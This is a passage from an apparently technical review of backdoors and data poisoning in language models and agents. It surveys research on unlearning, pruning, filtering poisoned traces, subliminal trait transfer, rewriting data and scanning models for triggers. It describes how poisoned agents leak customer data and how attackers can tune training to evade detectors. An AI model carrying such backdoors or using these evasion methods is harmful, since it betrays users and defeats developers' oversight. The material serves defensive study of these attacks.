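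The method requires the defender to know roughly what the unwanted response is. Sheshadri and colleagues used a general collection of harmful text, which suits a backdoor that produces harmful text. A shop would have to guess that its agent might send customer records to a stranger, then write examples of that. The method is also hard to tune, and the researchers tested it only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

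### Removing one backdoor to weaken another

Bouger and colleagues asked whether unlearning a known backdoor could also remove an unknown one. Their eight backdoors made a model switch to French or German, adopt a positive or negative tone, write in capitals or lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences. To remove one, they inserted its trigger into about 1% of the examples in a dataset of web text and left the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. Removal took only 20 training steps.

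In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the letter-case backdoors. Removing one backdoor also removed the other in Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. A developer could therefore plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too.

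The transfer worked when the two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. It largely failed for the fixed sentences, which kept appearing almost every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. This exception is worrying because the payload in Hu and colleagues' agents was also a fixed line of text. All eight triggers were strings of three uncommon words, so the models may have learned to ignore such strings. An attacker who knew about the defence could choose a different sort of trigger, or design a backdoor that changes the activations in an unusual way.

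*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested a similar method against word, sentence and paragraph triggers. Average attack success fell to between 2.9% and 5.9% on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, object that nobody has shown an attacker's backdoor will reliably disappear along with the defender's. The fixed sentences give that objection some support.

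One defense adds harmless extra data and then unlearns it, with a reported attack success rate of about 1%. But to detect whether a model needs treatment, it compares the model with a clean one, which a company that downloaded a suspicious model may not have.

### Cutting the backdoor out of the weights

Pruning disables the parts of the network that a backdoor relies on. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) observe that a trigger makes a harmful request look like a harmless one inside the model. They search for words that have this effect, then identify and disable the neurons involved. They don't need to find the attacker's own trigger, because other words also activated the backdoors in their tests.

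Across six open models, changing 0.1% of the neurons cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms and preserved about 97% of normal performance. A 95% cut would lower a 70% success rate to 3.5%, which could still be too high for an agent that reads the trigger many times a day. The search for these neurons also relies on the backdoor making the model accept harmful requests. A customer's request to change an address is harmless, so the search might find nothing unusual in the shop's agent.

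Editing the weights to remove a backdoor can also damage the model's safeguards. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that a backdoor's effect lay mostly along a single direction in the model's activations, and that this direction overlapped with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Simply deleting the backdoor direction made the model more likely to comply with such requests.

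They instead subtract only the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside the refusal directions. If $b$ is the backdoor direction, $u$ is that outside part and $W$ is a weight matrix, the edited matrix is

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

Since $b^{\top}u = \|u\|^2$, multiplying $W'$ on the left by $b^{\top}$ gives $b^{\top}W' = 0$, so the matrix's output no longer has any component along the backdoor direction. Its output along the refusal directions doesn't change, because $u$ is perpendicular to them. A second correction deals with small shifts from the edits that build up across layers.

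The method reduced attack success to 0% on backdoors that insert malicious code. Of these tests, this is probably the closest to an agent issuing a harmful command. But the defender must already know the trigger to calculate $b$. Kim and colleagues also note that earlier methods that work without the trigger give inconsistent results across models and attacks.

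## Why is poisoned data hard to find before training?

Developers can't rely on training on clean data to remove a backdoor, so it is better to keep poisoned examples out of the training data. They already filter that data heavily, but an attack may need only about a hundred bad examples, and some of those contain nothing a careful reader would object to.

### How good would a filter have to be?

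Suppose an attacker plants $n$ poisoned examples and a filter catches a share $t$ of them. If the attack works whenever at least $k$ examples get through, the filter stops it only when

$$n(1-t) < k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad t > 1 - \frac{k}{n}.$$

If an attacker plants twice as many examples as the attack needs, the filter must catch more than half of them to stop it. If the attacker plants ten times as many, the filter must catch more than 90%. Writing extra examples takes little effort, although getting them into the dataset may be harder. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters for pretraining data would need near-perfect recall (true positive rate).

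A stricter filter would catch more poisoned data but also flag more clean data. In a corpus of 100 million web pages, 2,500 of them poisoned, a filter that catches 95% of the poisoned pages and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would flag 2,375 poisoned pages and about a million clean ones, and miss 125 poisoned pages. Only about one in 420 flagged pages would be poisoned, and there would be too many for people to read.

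Deleting all the flagged pages might do little harm, since web pipelines already discard most of what they collect. It would do more harm if the false alarms were concentrated in something the model needs to learn, such as installation instructions. Fine-tuning traces are harder to spare, because a developer may have only a few thousand and must run a whole task to record each one.

### Four guardrail models as data screens

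Boisvert and colleagues measured how well existing tools screen agent data by running their poisoned datasets through four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. Each cell of the table gives the share of poisoned data a model caught, then the share of clean data it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning, web | Direct poisoning, retail | Environment poisoning, web | Environment poisoning, retail |
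|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

None of the four models detected more than 8% of the directly poisoned traces. In the retail portion, all four flagged a larger share of the clean traces than of the poisoned ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 51.8% of the clean retail traces because it is sensitive to personal information, and support agents routinely handle addresses and card numbers.

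The scoring partly explains GPT-OSS-Safeguard's low detection rate. On the environment-poisoned retail traces, a flag counted only if it pointed to the step that contained the attack, and the model repeatedly flagged customers' messages instead. A developer who deleted every trace with any flag would probably remove more of the poison than the table suggests, but would also lose about half the clean data.

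AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the environment-poisoned web traces, by far the best result. Those traces still contained the instruction that had misled the teacher model, so there was suspicious text to find. The directly poisoned web traces had a similar leak but no such instruction, and AprielGuard caught only 3.2% of them. It seems to have detected the instruction rather than the leak. Even with the instruction present, it caught only 9.7% of the retail traces.

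Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard detected none of the environment-poisoned data. Boisvert and colleagues think the injected instruction misled the guardrail models too. But these two models had caught at most 1% of the directly poisoned data, so their detection rates could fall by no more than one percentage point.

The web dataset contained 1,242 poisoned examples, so AprielGuard would leave

$$1{,}242 \times (1 - 0.693) \approx 381.$$

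(Boisvert and colleagues give 372.) Either figure is well above the 225 that caused some leaks under direct poisoning, so an agent trained on the filtered data would probably leak at least sometimes. The researchers inferred this from the counts and didn't train such an agent, so its leak rate is unknown. A filter would have needed to catch about 82% of the poison to leave only 225.

At the highest detection rate on the retail data, 158 of the 200 poisoned traces go undetected, and 100 had been enough for a near-perfect attack. All four guardrail models are general safety tools, though, so a detector built for agent traces might do better.

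### Why a trace is harder to judge than a sentence

A filter can often recognise a threat or an insult from the sentence alone, but a harmful tool call can look like a routine one. The shop's agent properly sends customers' names and addresses to a parcel carrier many times a day. The same call is theft if the server belongs to an attacker, and at least suspicious if the customer only asked about opening hours. A reviewer has to know what the customer wanted and which servers the shop's partners use. Boisvert and colleagues say the guardrails failed because they examine inputs and outputs in isolation.

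In one trace from Dixit's experiment, an agent checks how busy the processor is, finds a program belonging to an unrelated service, and lowers that program's priority. The first two steps would be routine maintenance in another trace, and only the third step makes them part of the attack.

*Trust No Tool* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents in use, is designed so that no single string reveals an attack. Its tools become harmful only when the final call combines certain details and omits others that would have made it safe. The benchmark doesn't involve training data, but an attacker could presumably write poisoned traces in the same way.

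Simple rules might catch some attacks that the guardrail models missed. A developer who listed every outside address in the retail traces would probably notice an unfamiliar server that appeared 200 times. But the list wouldn't help against a payload that sent the data through the shop's own email tool.

### Poison that looks like ordinary text

One of the rule-stating documents from Hu and colleagues' experiment resembles a programmer's note about a routine repair. It mentions in passing that a folder now needs an extra installation step. That step is the attacker's command, but the document contains no odd string for a filter to search for.

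Hu and colleagues argue that this gives anomaly filters little to detect. They may be too pessimistic about their own attack, since its documents all pointed to the same web address. A search for unfamiliar addresses from which many unrelated pages tell readers to download and run code could well find half a million such documents, though it would be less likely to find 250.

An attacker can also keep both the trigger and the payload out of the data. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared anywhere in the training text. Training on any passage moves a model's weights in a particular direction, which the gradient of the error determines. The researchers looked for a different passage, $x^{(p)}$, that would move the weights in nearly the same direction as the secret itself:

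$$\max_{x^{(p)}} \; \cos\!\left(\nabla_\theta L^{(s)},\; \nabla_\theta L^{(p)}(x^{(p)})\right).$$

Here $L^{(s)}$ is the model's error on the secret response, given the secret prompt, and $L^{(p)}$ is its error on the poisoned passage. If the cosine were 1, learning the passage would push the weights in the same direction as learning the secret.

Bouaziz and colleagues calculated these passages using one trained model, scattered them through a corpus, and trained new models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. Less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. The new models learned the secrets so well that the probability of doing so well by chance was below 1 in $10^{55}$, and their benchmark scores did not drop significantly.

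It would be hard to turn this into an attack on an agent. The secrets were random tokens, and the test was whether each token of the response appeared among the model's 20 or so most likely predictions. An attacker would need the model to reliably issue a command, which is much harder to achieve. The attacker would also have to know the model's design and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The calculation that produces the passages doesn't favor readable prose, so a quality filter might discard them as gibberish even if nobody guessed their purpose. Bouaziz and colleagues mainly propose the method as a way for a dataset's owner to prove that someone has trained on it.

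### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers made up of three-digit numbers and separators, so a reviewer of the training data would have seen no mention of cats. After they trained a student model on 10,000 of these lists, it named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

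Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained the student models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. The trait transferred best when the add-on was neither very small nor very large, and didn't transfer at all when they trained the whole model.

The effect also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which acted somewhat like a trigger. Before training, one student named wolves in 9% of answers. After training, it named them in 50% of answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without one.

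Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect was usually absent when they trained all of a model's weights. Restricting how far training could change the model strengthened the effect, as did adding more data. Developers might have expected both to weaken a hidden bias.

Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between models with different starting weights. Their explanation was that imitating a teacher on any data makes a student more like that teacher if both began from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that shared starting weights help but aren't necessary. In small open models, some transfer survived differences in starting weights, training data, size and architecture.

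Transfer was usually much weaker between different models, however. Among students that named the animal more readily than every control student, Tang and colleagues found a median gain of 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. The median gain was 0.8 points when the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data. The researchers also produced transfer in a model with 160 million parameters while training all of its weights, so LoRA isn't required either.

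Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. In the same family of models, artificial lists that copied only these frequencies produced 40% to 92% of the effect. Comparing whole datasets might therefore reveal a bias that no single list shows.

Passing on a favourite animal is very different from passing on a terminal command. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) gets somewhat closer to the second by adjusting the teacher's internal activations instead of prompting it. Students then assigned a higher probability to specific multi-word phrases, which teachers given only a prompt had failed to pass on. A higher probability doesn't mean that a student would write the phrase, let alone issue it as a tool call.

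In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect with ordinary questions and answers. They told a teacher model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer briefly. They then deleted every answer that referred to the target or that a judge model rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining data looked like a collection of short answers, but student models from other families still learned to name the target as their favourite.

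The researchers tried 11 defences on the data. On one teacher's datasets, the main filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same as for clean data. One of these filters was a judge model that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked. GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64% of answers after training on the Reagan data this judge had filtered, compared with 80% after training on data with a random tenth removed. A similarly informed judge caught every example of two other hidden encodings, so the missed examples weren't simply due to weak filters. Even a classifier trained on real samples of the poison fully stopped only one of the four attacks.

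The attack does need a lot of poisoned data. In most tests the whole dataset came from the biased teacher, and success depended on the poisoned share rather than the number of examples: 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. A hundred examples slipped into someone else's dataset would probably do nothing. The danger is greater for a developer who takes an entire dataset from one supplier or one teacher model. The student models also learned an opinion rather than an action, even in a version with a trigger.

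Dixit's experiment is the nearest equivalent for agents. Removing every harmful action from the traces barely changed how often the trained agent leaked, and the tool names in the traces did not indicate malicious intent. Dixit suggests replacing tool names and arguments with random synonyms to test whether the tendency to leak lies in the wording or the order of the steps.

### Records, hashes and signatures

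If reading an example can't settle whether it is safe, knowing its origin may help. A provenance record lists where a piece of data came from and how the developer produced it. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for recording the provenance of agent traces at the company Writer. Each dataset's name encodes the source of its tasks, the teacher models and the software that ran them. If Writer learned that one of its teachers had a backdoor, it could find every dataset that teacher helped make.

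To improve quality, Writer also filters its traces for problems such as repetition and excessive errors, checks that the task succeeded, and has two judge models evaluate them. A trace in which an agent leaks an address and then completes the order would pass the success check, and might well pass the others.

For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages that let visitors post without an account, or giving those pages less weight in training. That would make planted comments less effective, but it would also reduce the amount of informal conversation the model learns from.

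Hashes and digital signatures can't reveal data that was already bad when it was hashed or signed. A signature shows who vouched for a dataset, but in environment poisoning the developer's own pipeline records the malicious traces, so the developer would sign them in good faith. The provenance record would accurately list a trusted teacher and a real website. If it also listed every page the teacher had visited, an investigator who later discovered the hostile page could find the affected traces.

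### Tracing a bad action back to its data

Once a model has misbehaved, a developer can look for the training examples responsible. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests this on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned with a trigger that changed the tone of the response. Starting from a prompt that set off the backdoor, the best method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

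This would let the shop start from one leak and find the rest of the poisoned traces, and perhaps the supplier who sold them. But the shop has to catch the agent leaking first, and by then the agent has already been trained on the poisoned traces and may have done damage.

### Rewriting the data

Developers can also try to destroy poison without finding it, by having a language model rewrite all the training data. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) guided each rewrite by giving the rewriting model a few similar, harmless examples from a trusted dataset. They tested the method on four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, against five backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests.

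Rewriting with trusted examples cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, which would still leave an agent far from safe. Results varied by model, with 16.5% of attacks still succeeding on one and 44.6% on another. Without the trusted examples, the average fell only to 40.2%. The rewriting didn't lower any model's average score on standard benchmarks, but it added about 38% to the total running time in a timing test. Halloran and Bhatt prove, under their assumptions, that the trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but the proof doesn't establish how likely.

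Rewriting training documents removes poison most effectively when the poison looks artificial. Graf and colleagues had a language model rephrase poisoned web pages in the style of Wikipedia, a technique for improving pretraining data. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents and an odd trigger string in 6.7%, but planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. An attacker could make up for the claims that were removed by planting about 50% more documents.

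The best documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment were also claims, and their ordinary trigger looked like a normal file path. A faithful paraphrase would probably preserve both, though nobody has tested this. Paraphrasing had mixed results against the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted. When they had another model reword every answer in the Reagan data, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time, but the rate for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 78% to 24%.

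Agent traces are harder to rewrite than prose because a tool call needs an exact format and the right arguments. A developer would probably tell the rewriting model to leave the calls unchanged, so a malicious call would stay in the data. If the model were allowed to change calls, it would first have to recognise which ones were wrong, which the guardrail models mostly couldn't do.

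## Can testing or inspection reveal a compromised model?

If poisoned data gets past the filters, a developer or buyer can still examine the trained model before connecting it to any tools. Researchers have found many planted backdoors this way, mostly in small models with a short, fixed trigger. But each method needs something a real defender may not have. The one detector that researchers have tried on poisoned agents flagged nearly everything, clean or not.

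### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers usually test a new model on standard benchmarks, and poisoned models score about as well as clean ones because the questions don't contain the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared poisoned models with models given the same fine-tuning without the poison. Average scores on four benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5%.

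Scores on one of the four tests, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by up to 10%. They fell in models that had learned to stop refusing harmful requests and rose in models that had learned to write negatively. Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such shifts, but a defender would need the matching clean model to see one, and in their own scenario the defender doesn't have it.

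Testing on realistic requests doesn't help much either. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, a thousand tests have only about a 10% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 tests. If only the attacker uses the trigger phrase, ordinary requests will never contain it.

A tester cannot try every possible trigger phrase. A small model's vocabulary may have about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly $6 \times 10^{18}$ phrases of four tokens. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 200,000 years. The trigger could also be a topic or a situation rather than a specific phrase.

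A tester can instead start with a random phrase and use the model's gradients to change it, token by token, until the model misbehaves. This method has worked poorly. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), gradient searches in a public competition to find hidden triggers recovered about 16% of them, roughly the same share as random sentences.

### What the defender has to work with

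Better methods exist, but which of them a defender can use depends on four things:

- **The weights.** A company that downloads an open model has them. A company that pays to use someone else's model over the internet can normally only send inputs and read outputs.
- **The training data.** Developers have their own, but few publish it, and an attacker who trained the model can delete it.
- **A clean reference model.** A fine-tuned model can be compared with the one it started from. This is no help if the poison entered during pretraining, because then both models contain the backdoor.
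- **Knowledge of the feared behaviour.** The shop would think to check whether its agent leaks addresses. It might not think to check whether the agent favours one parcel carrier.

### A scanner that looks for memorised poison

A scanner from Microsoft needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on the finding that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. When they prompted 12 poisoned models to produce text from their training data, the examples that came back most often all contained the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

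1. It gives the model the markers that normally come before a user's message, but no message. The model fills the gap with text of its own, which often resembles its training data. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model chooses each token.
2. It groups similar outputs, picks the largest group, and keeps the short strings that appear in at least a third of its members. It then joins strings that overlap. Biologists use the same approach to find repeated patterns in DNA.
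3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much the model's internal processing and output look like those of a model that has met its trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step combines three signals, averaged over the prompts:

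$$\text{score}(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \big(c_1 A(x,p) + c_2 H(x,p) + c_3 D(x,p)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $p$ is an ordinary prompt, and the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ weight the signals. A low score is suspicious.

The first signal, $A$, comes from attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. $A$ is low when the prompt's tokens draw little on the candidate, as they do with a trigger, because poisoned models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second, $H$, is low when the model's next tokens are highly predictable, as they are when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The third, $D$, is low when the candidate makes the model's usual reply unlikely.

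Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence. It missed the other five because the trigger either wasn't on the list of candidates or ranked too low. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, and flagged none of the 13 clean models.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because many of the backdoors also responded to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could make detection harder by training the model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge but didn't test.

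Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their method as needing no knowledge of the payload. That is true of the first three steps, but the last needs some way to recognise misbehaviour. For fixed sentences, the scanner checks whether the model starts giving nearly the same reply to unrelated prompts. For insecure code, it uses a program that looks for known flaws to check whether the candidate at least doubles their frequency. To scan the shop's agent, someone would have to write a similar check for tool calls and include realistic tool results in the prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested neither a tool-call check nor prompts of this kind.

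The method also fails if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on a 7B model they had trained to answer obsessive Harry Potter fans with quotations from the villain. They sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor's subject, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

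The result from Haselhorst and colleagues is weaker evidence against the scanner than it may seem, because they examined one model and used plain sampling with one setting instead of the full procedure. But their trigger was an attitude that people can express in many ways, so the model had no single string to repeat, whereas the scanner's original tests mainly used fixed phrases.

### How much would an alarm mean?

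Thirteen clean models with no false alarms are too small a sample to confidently rule out a false positive rate of around 20%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no false alarms would still be $0.8^{13}$, or about 5%.

That uncertainty matters because poisoned models are probably rare. Suppose a site that hosts 100,000 models scans all of them, and one in 1,000 is poisoned. At the detection rate in the fixed-sentence test, the scanner would find 88 of the 100 poisoned models. The number of false alarms depends on a rate that nobody has measured precisely:

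| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47% |

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models and get no false alarms.

The scanner's actual rate may be far below 20%. Its alarms also come with a candidate trigger that an analyst can try on the model, so dismissing a false alarm might take minutes. But the figure of one in 1,000 is a guess. Matsuoka found no confirmed case among released models, and if poisoned models are rarer than one in 1,000, an even smaller share of the alarms would be true.

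A scan that raises no alarm is also hard to interpret, because the 88% detection rate applies to models that Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly poisoned themselves, with one trigger and one payload. An attacker who knows about the scanner would poison a model differently. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

A defender who has a clean reference model can look for inputs that the two models process differently. The difficulty is that any two models differ in many harmless ways. Haselhorst and colleagues reduce those differences by fine-tuning the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then score each new prompt $x$ by the difference that remains,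 added up over the layers $l$:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\| h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|.$$

They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. For the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although ordinary questions about the books didn't set off the backdoor. Another model gave slanted political answers only to users who both claimed a federal job and asked for a policy view. Prompts about each half of that trigger scored in the top 5%. An auditor who knew nothing about either backdoor could have used the rankings to decide which themes to investigate.

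The test somewhat favored the method, because the researchers made sure a few of the 518 groups were close to the triggers. The method also relies on prompts related to the trigger scoring highly, and a trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related prompts. The method worked less well when the clean model came from a different family. In that case, for one backdoor, none of the ten highest-scoring groups under one of the two measures was relevant.

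Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the backdoor, as an attacker might, by adding a penalty during training whenever the Harry Potter model's activations moved away from the clean model's. The penalty made the backdoor harder to detect but also weakened it, and it responded to only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%.

Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise, and how much it weakened the backdoor depended on the payload. Backdoors that made a model write negatively still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts in models of up to 7 billion parameters. For backdoors that stopped a model refusing harmful requests, the rate fell from 39% to 9%. An 8-billion-parameter model stopped working. Neither group tried to disguise a harmful tool call.

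### A list that already contains the answer

*ToxScreen* is a collection of about 800 poisoned models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing detection methods. Each model has one of four payloads: it complies with harmful requests, labels harmful messages as safe, writes negatively about everything, or writes negatively about one person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean reference model.

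Hughes and colleagues found that three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, strings that make even an unpoisoned model misbehave.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17.

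However, the researchers had included the planted trigger in the list, and they inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment shows that a defender can often recognise the trigger after guessing it, but finding it is much harder. A defender could test every possible single-token trigger with several million prompts, but there are billions of possible two-token triggers.

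Recognition also failed on some models. One 4B model labelled harmful messages as safe with 97% of the random tokens, so the trigger's first-place ranking did not help identify it. In another test on the same base model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could rule out most of the misleading candidates by also measuring how a string affected the link between the model's input, its weights and its tendency to refuse. Nearly all the planted triggers passed this second check.

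Triggers based on meaning may be easier to find by accident. One model learned its backdoor from various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, in up to 97% of tests. A defender who tried a few hundred broad topics might well have found that backdoor without thinking of Biden.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method examines how fine-tuning changed the suspect model's weights, without running the model, and identifies the token that the change affects most. If a model has learned to detect a particular word, its weights should respond unusually strongly to that word.

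Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between one of the suspect's weight matrices and the same matrix in a clean model, and let $x_l[k]$ be the internal representation of token $k$ when it reaches layer $l$. Khilar obtains this representation by running the original model, which the defender trusts. The effect of fine-tuning on the token is

$$\sigma_l(k) = \text{average of } \big\|\Delta W\, x_l[k]\big\| \text{ over the matrices that read the token at layer } l.$$

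By itself this number is nearly useless, because fine-tuning a model on almost anything affects the same tokens most. Two unrelated clean versions of one model gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with several clean fine-tuned versions:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)},$$

where $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the average and the standard deviation of that token's score among the clean versions. The method reports the token with the highest $z$ in any of the early layers it reads, after discarding punctuation and very short fragments.

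Khilar fixed these rules in advance and then applied them to newly poisoned models. In all 14, the reported token was part of the trigger phrase. The vocabularies had about 50,000 tokens, so this is very unlikely to have happened by chance.

The method failed against an attacker who trained the model to evade it. Khilar added a training penalty that kept the trigger's score low, and tested it at four strengths on two triggers. Recovery fell to 0 out of 2 at every strength, while the backdoor still worked every time and the model's normal accuracy didn't change. In all eight models, the trigger still had the highest score in at least one layer, so a defender who checked the top token at each layer would have seen it. That check would also turn up more innocent tokens, and Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms it would cause. Another evasion kept the backdoor out of the layers that the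 method examines and reduced recovery to 0 out of 16.

These evasions require control over the training process, which the publisher of a poisoned model has. Someone who sells a developer a few bad traces, or posts comments for a crawler to collect, lacks that control, so a detector that a publisher can defeat may still work against poisoned data alone. But nobody has tested Khilar's method on data poisoned by an outsider, and in the existing tests the trigger was present in an eighth of the fine-tuning examples.

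It is also unclear whether the method would work on larger models. The models in the main count had fewer than half a billion parameters, and their backdoor only made them agree with a user's wrong answer. Khilar cites TrojAI, a US government research programme, which concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and much less well on large, complex ones. Another detector in Khilar's review separated poisoned from clean add-ons perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but did little better than chance for one with 7 billion.

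### Probes, and the one test on agents

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that simple probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that trigger the backdoor. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model doesn't have those prompts, and a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears.

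Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, examined what happens inside a backdoored model when a prompt contains its trigger. They studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with harmless backdoors that switched the language from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Some features separated triggered prompts almost perfectly from ordinary text and from requests for translation.

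But the researchers knew the trigger and used it to choose the features. Many of the features that recognised the trigger also had little effect on the model's output, since disabling them rarely stopped the language switch. An auditor who found such a feature would have good evidence of a trigger but might not have found the part of the model that carries out the payload.

*Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, describes a method that finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights, then flags inputs that produce unusual activations along those directions. According to Khilar's summary, the method caught between 56% and 100% of backdoor prompts in the paper's own tests, with false alarms on at most 1% of clean prompts.

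Boisvert and colleagues tried it on their poisoned agents. It flagged all the attacks, but it also raised false alarms at a rate of 97% to 100%. The value of an alarm depends on how much more often it occurs with an attack than without one:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{no attack} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

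The last fraction was between 1 and 1.03 in this test, so an alarm gave the defender almost no information. This may be because fine-tuning a chat model to use tools changes it so much that all of its new work looks unusual. If so, other methods that compare a model before and after fine-tuning could have the same problem with agents, but nobody has checked.

| Method | What the defender needs besides the weights | Payloads in the tests | Tested on agents' actions? |
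|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | A way to recognise the payload | Fixed sentence, insecure code | No |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean reference model and varied prompts | Mostly chat replies | No |
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | Knowledge of the payload and a list containing the trigger | Unsafe or biased replies, wrong safety labels | No |
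| Weight reading (Khilar) | The original model and several clean fine-tuned versions | Agreement with wrong answers | No |
| Sparse autoencoders (Antoun and colleagues) | The trigger | Switch of language | No |
| *Watch the Weights* | The original model and sample inputs | Several, including agents' actions | Yes, with almost constant false alarms |

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Better detectors will never help against some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the loan amount.

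Call the honestly trained model $h$ and the backdoored one $\tilde{h}$. The backdoor is undetectable if every test $D$ that runs in a reasonable time gives nearly the same results on both:

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\big| \approx 0.$$

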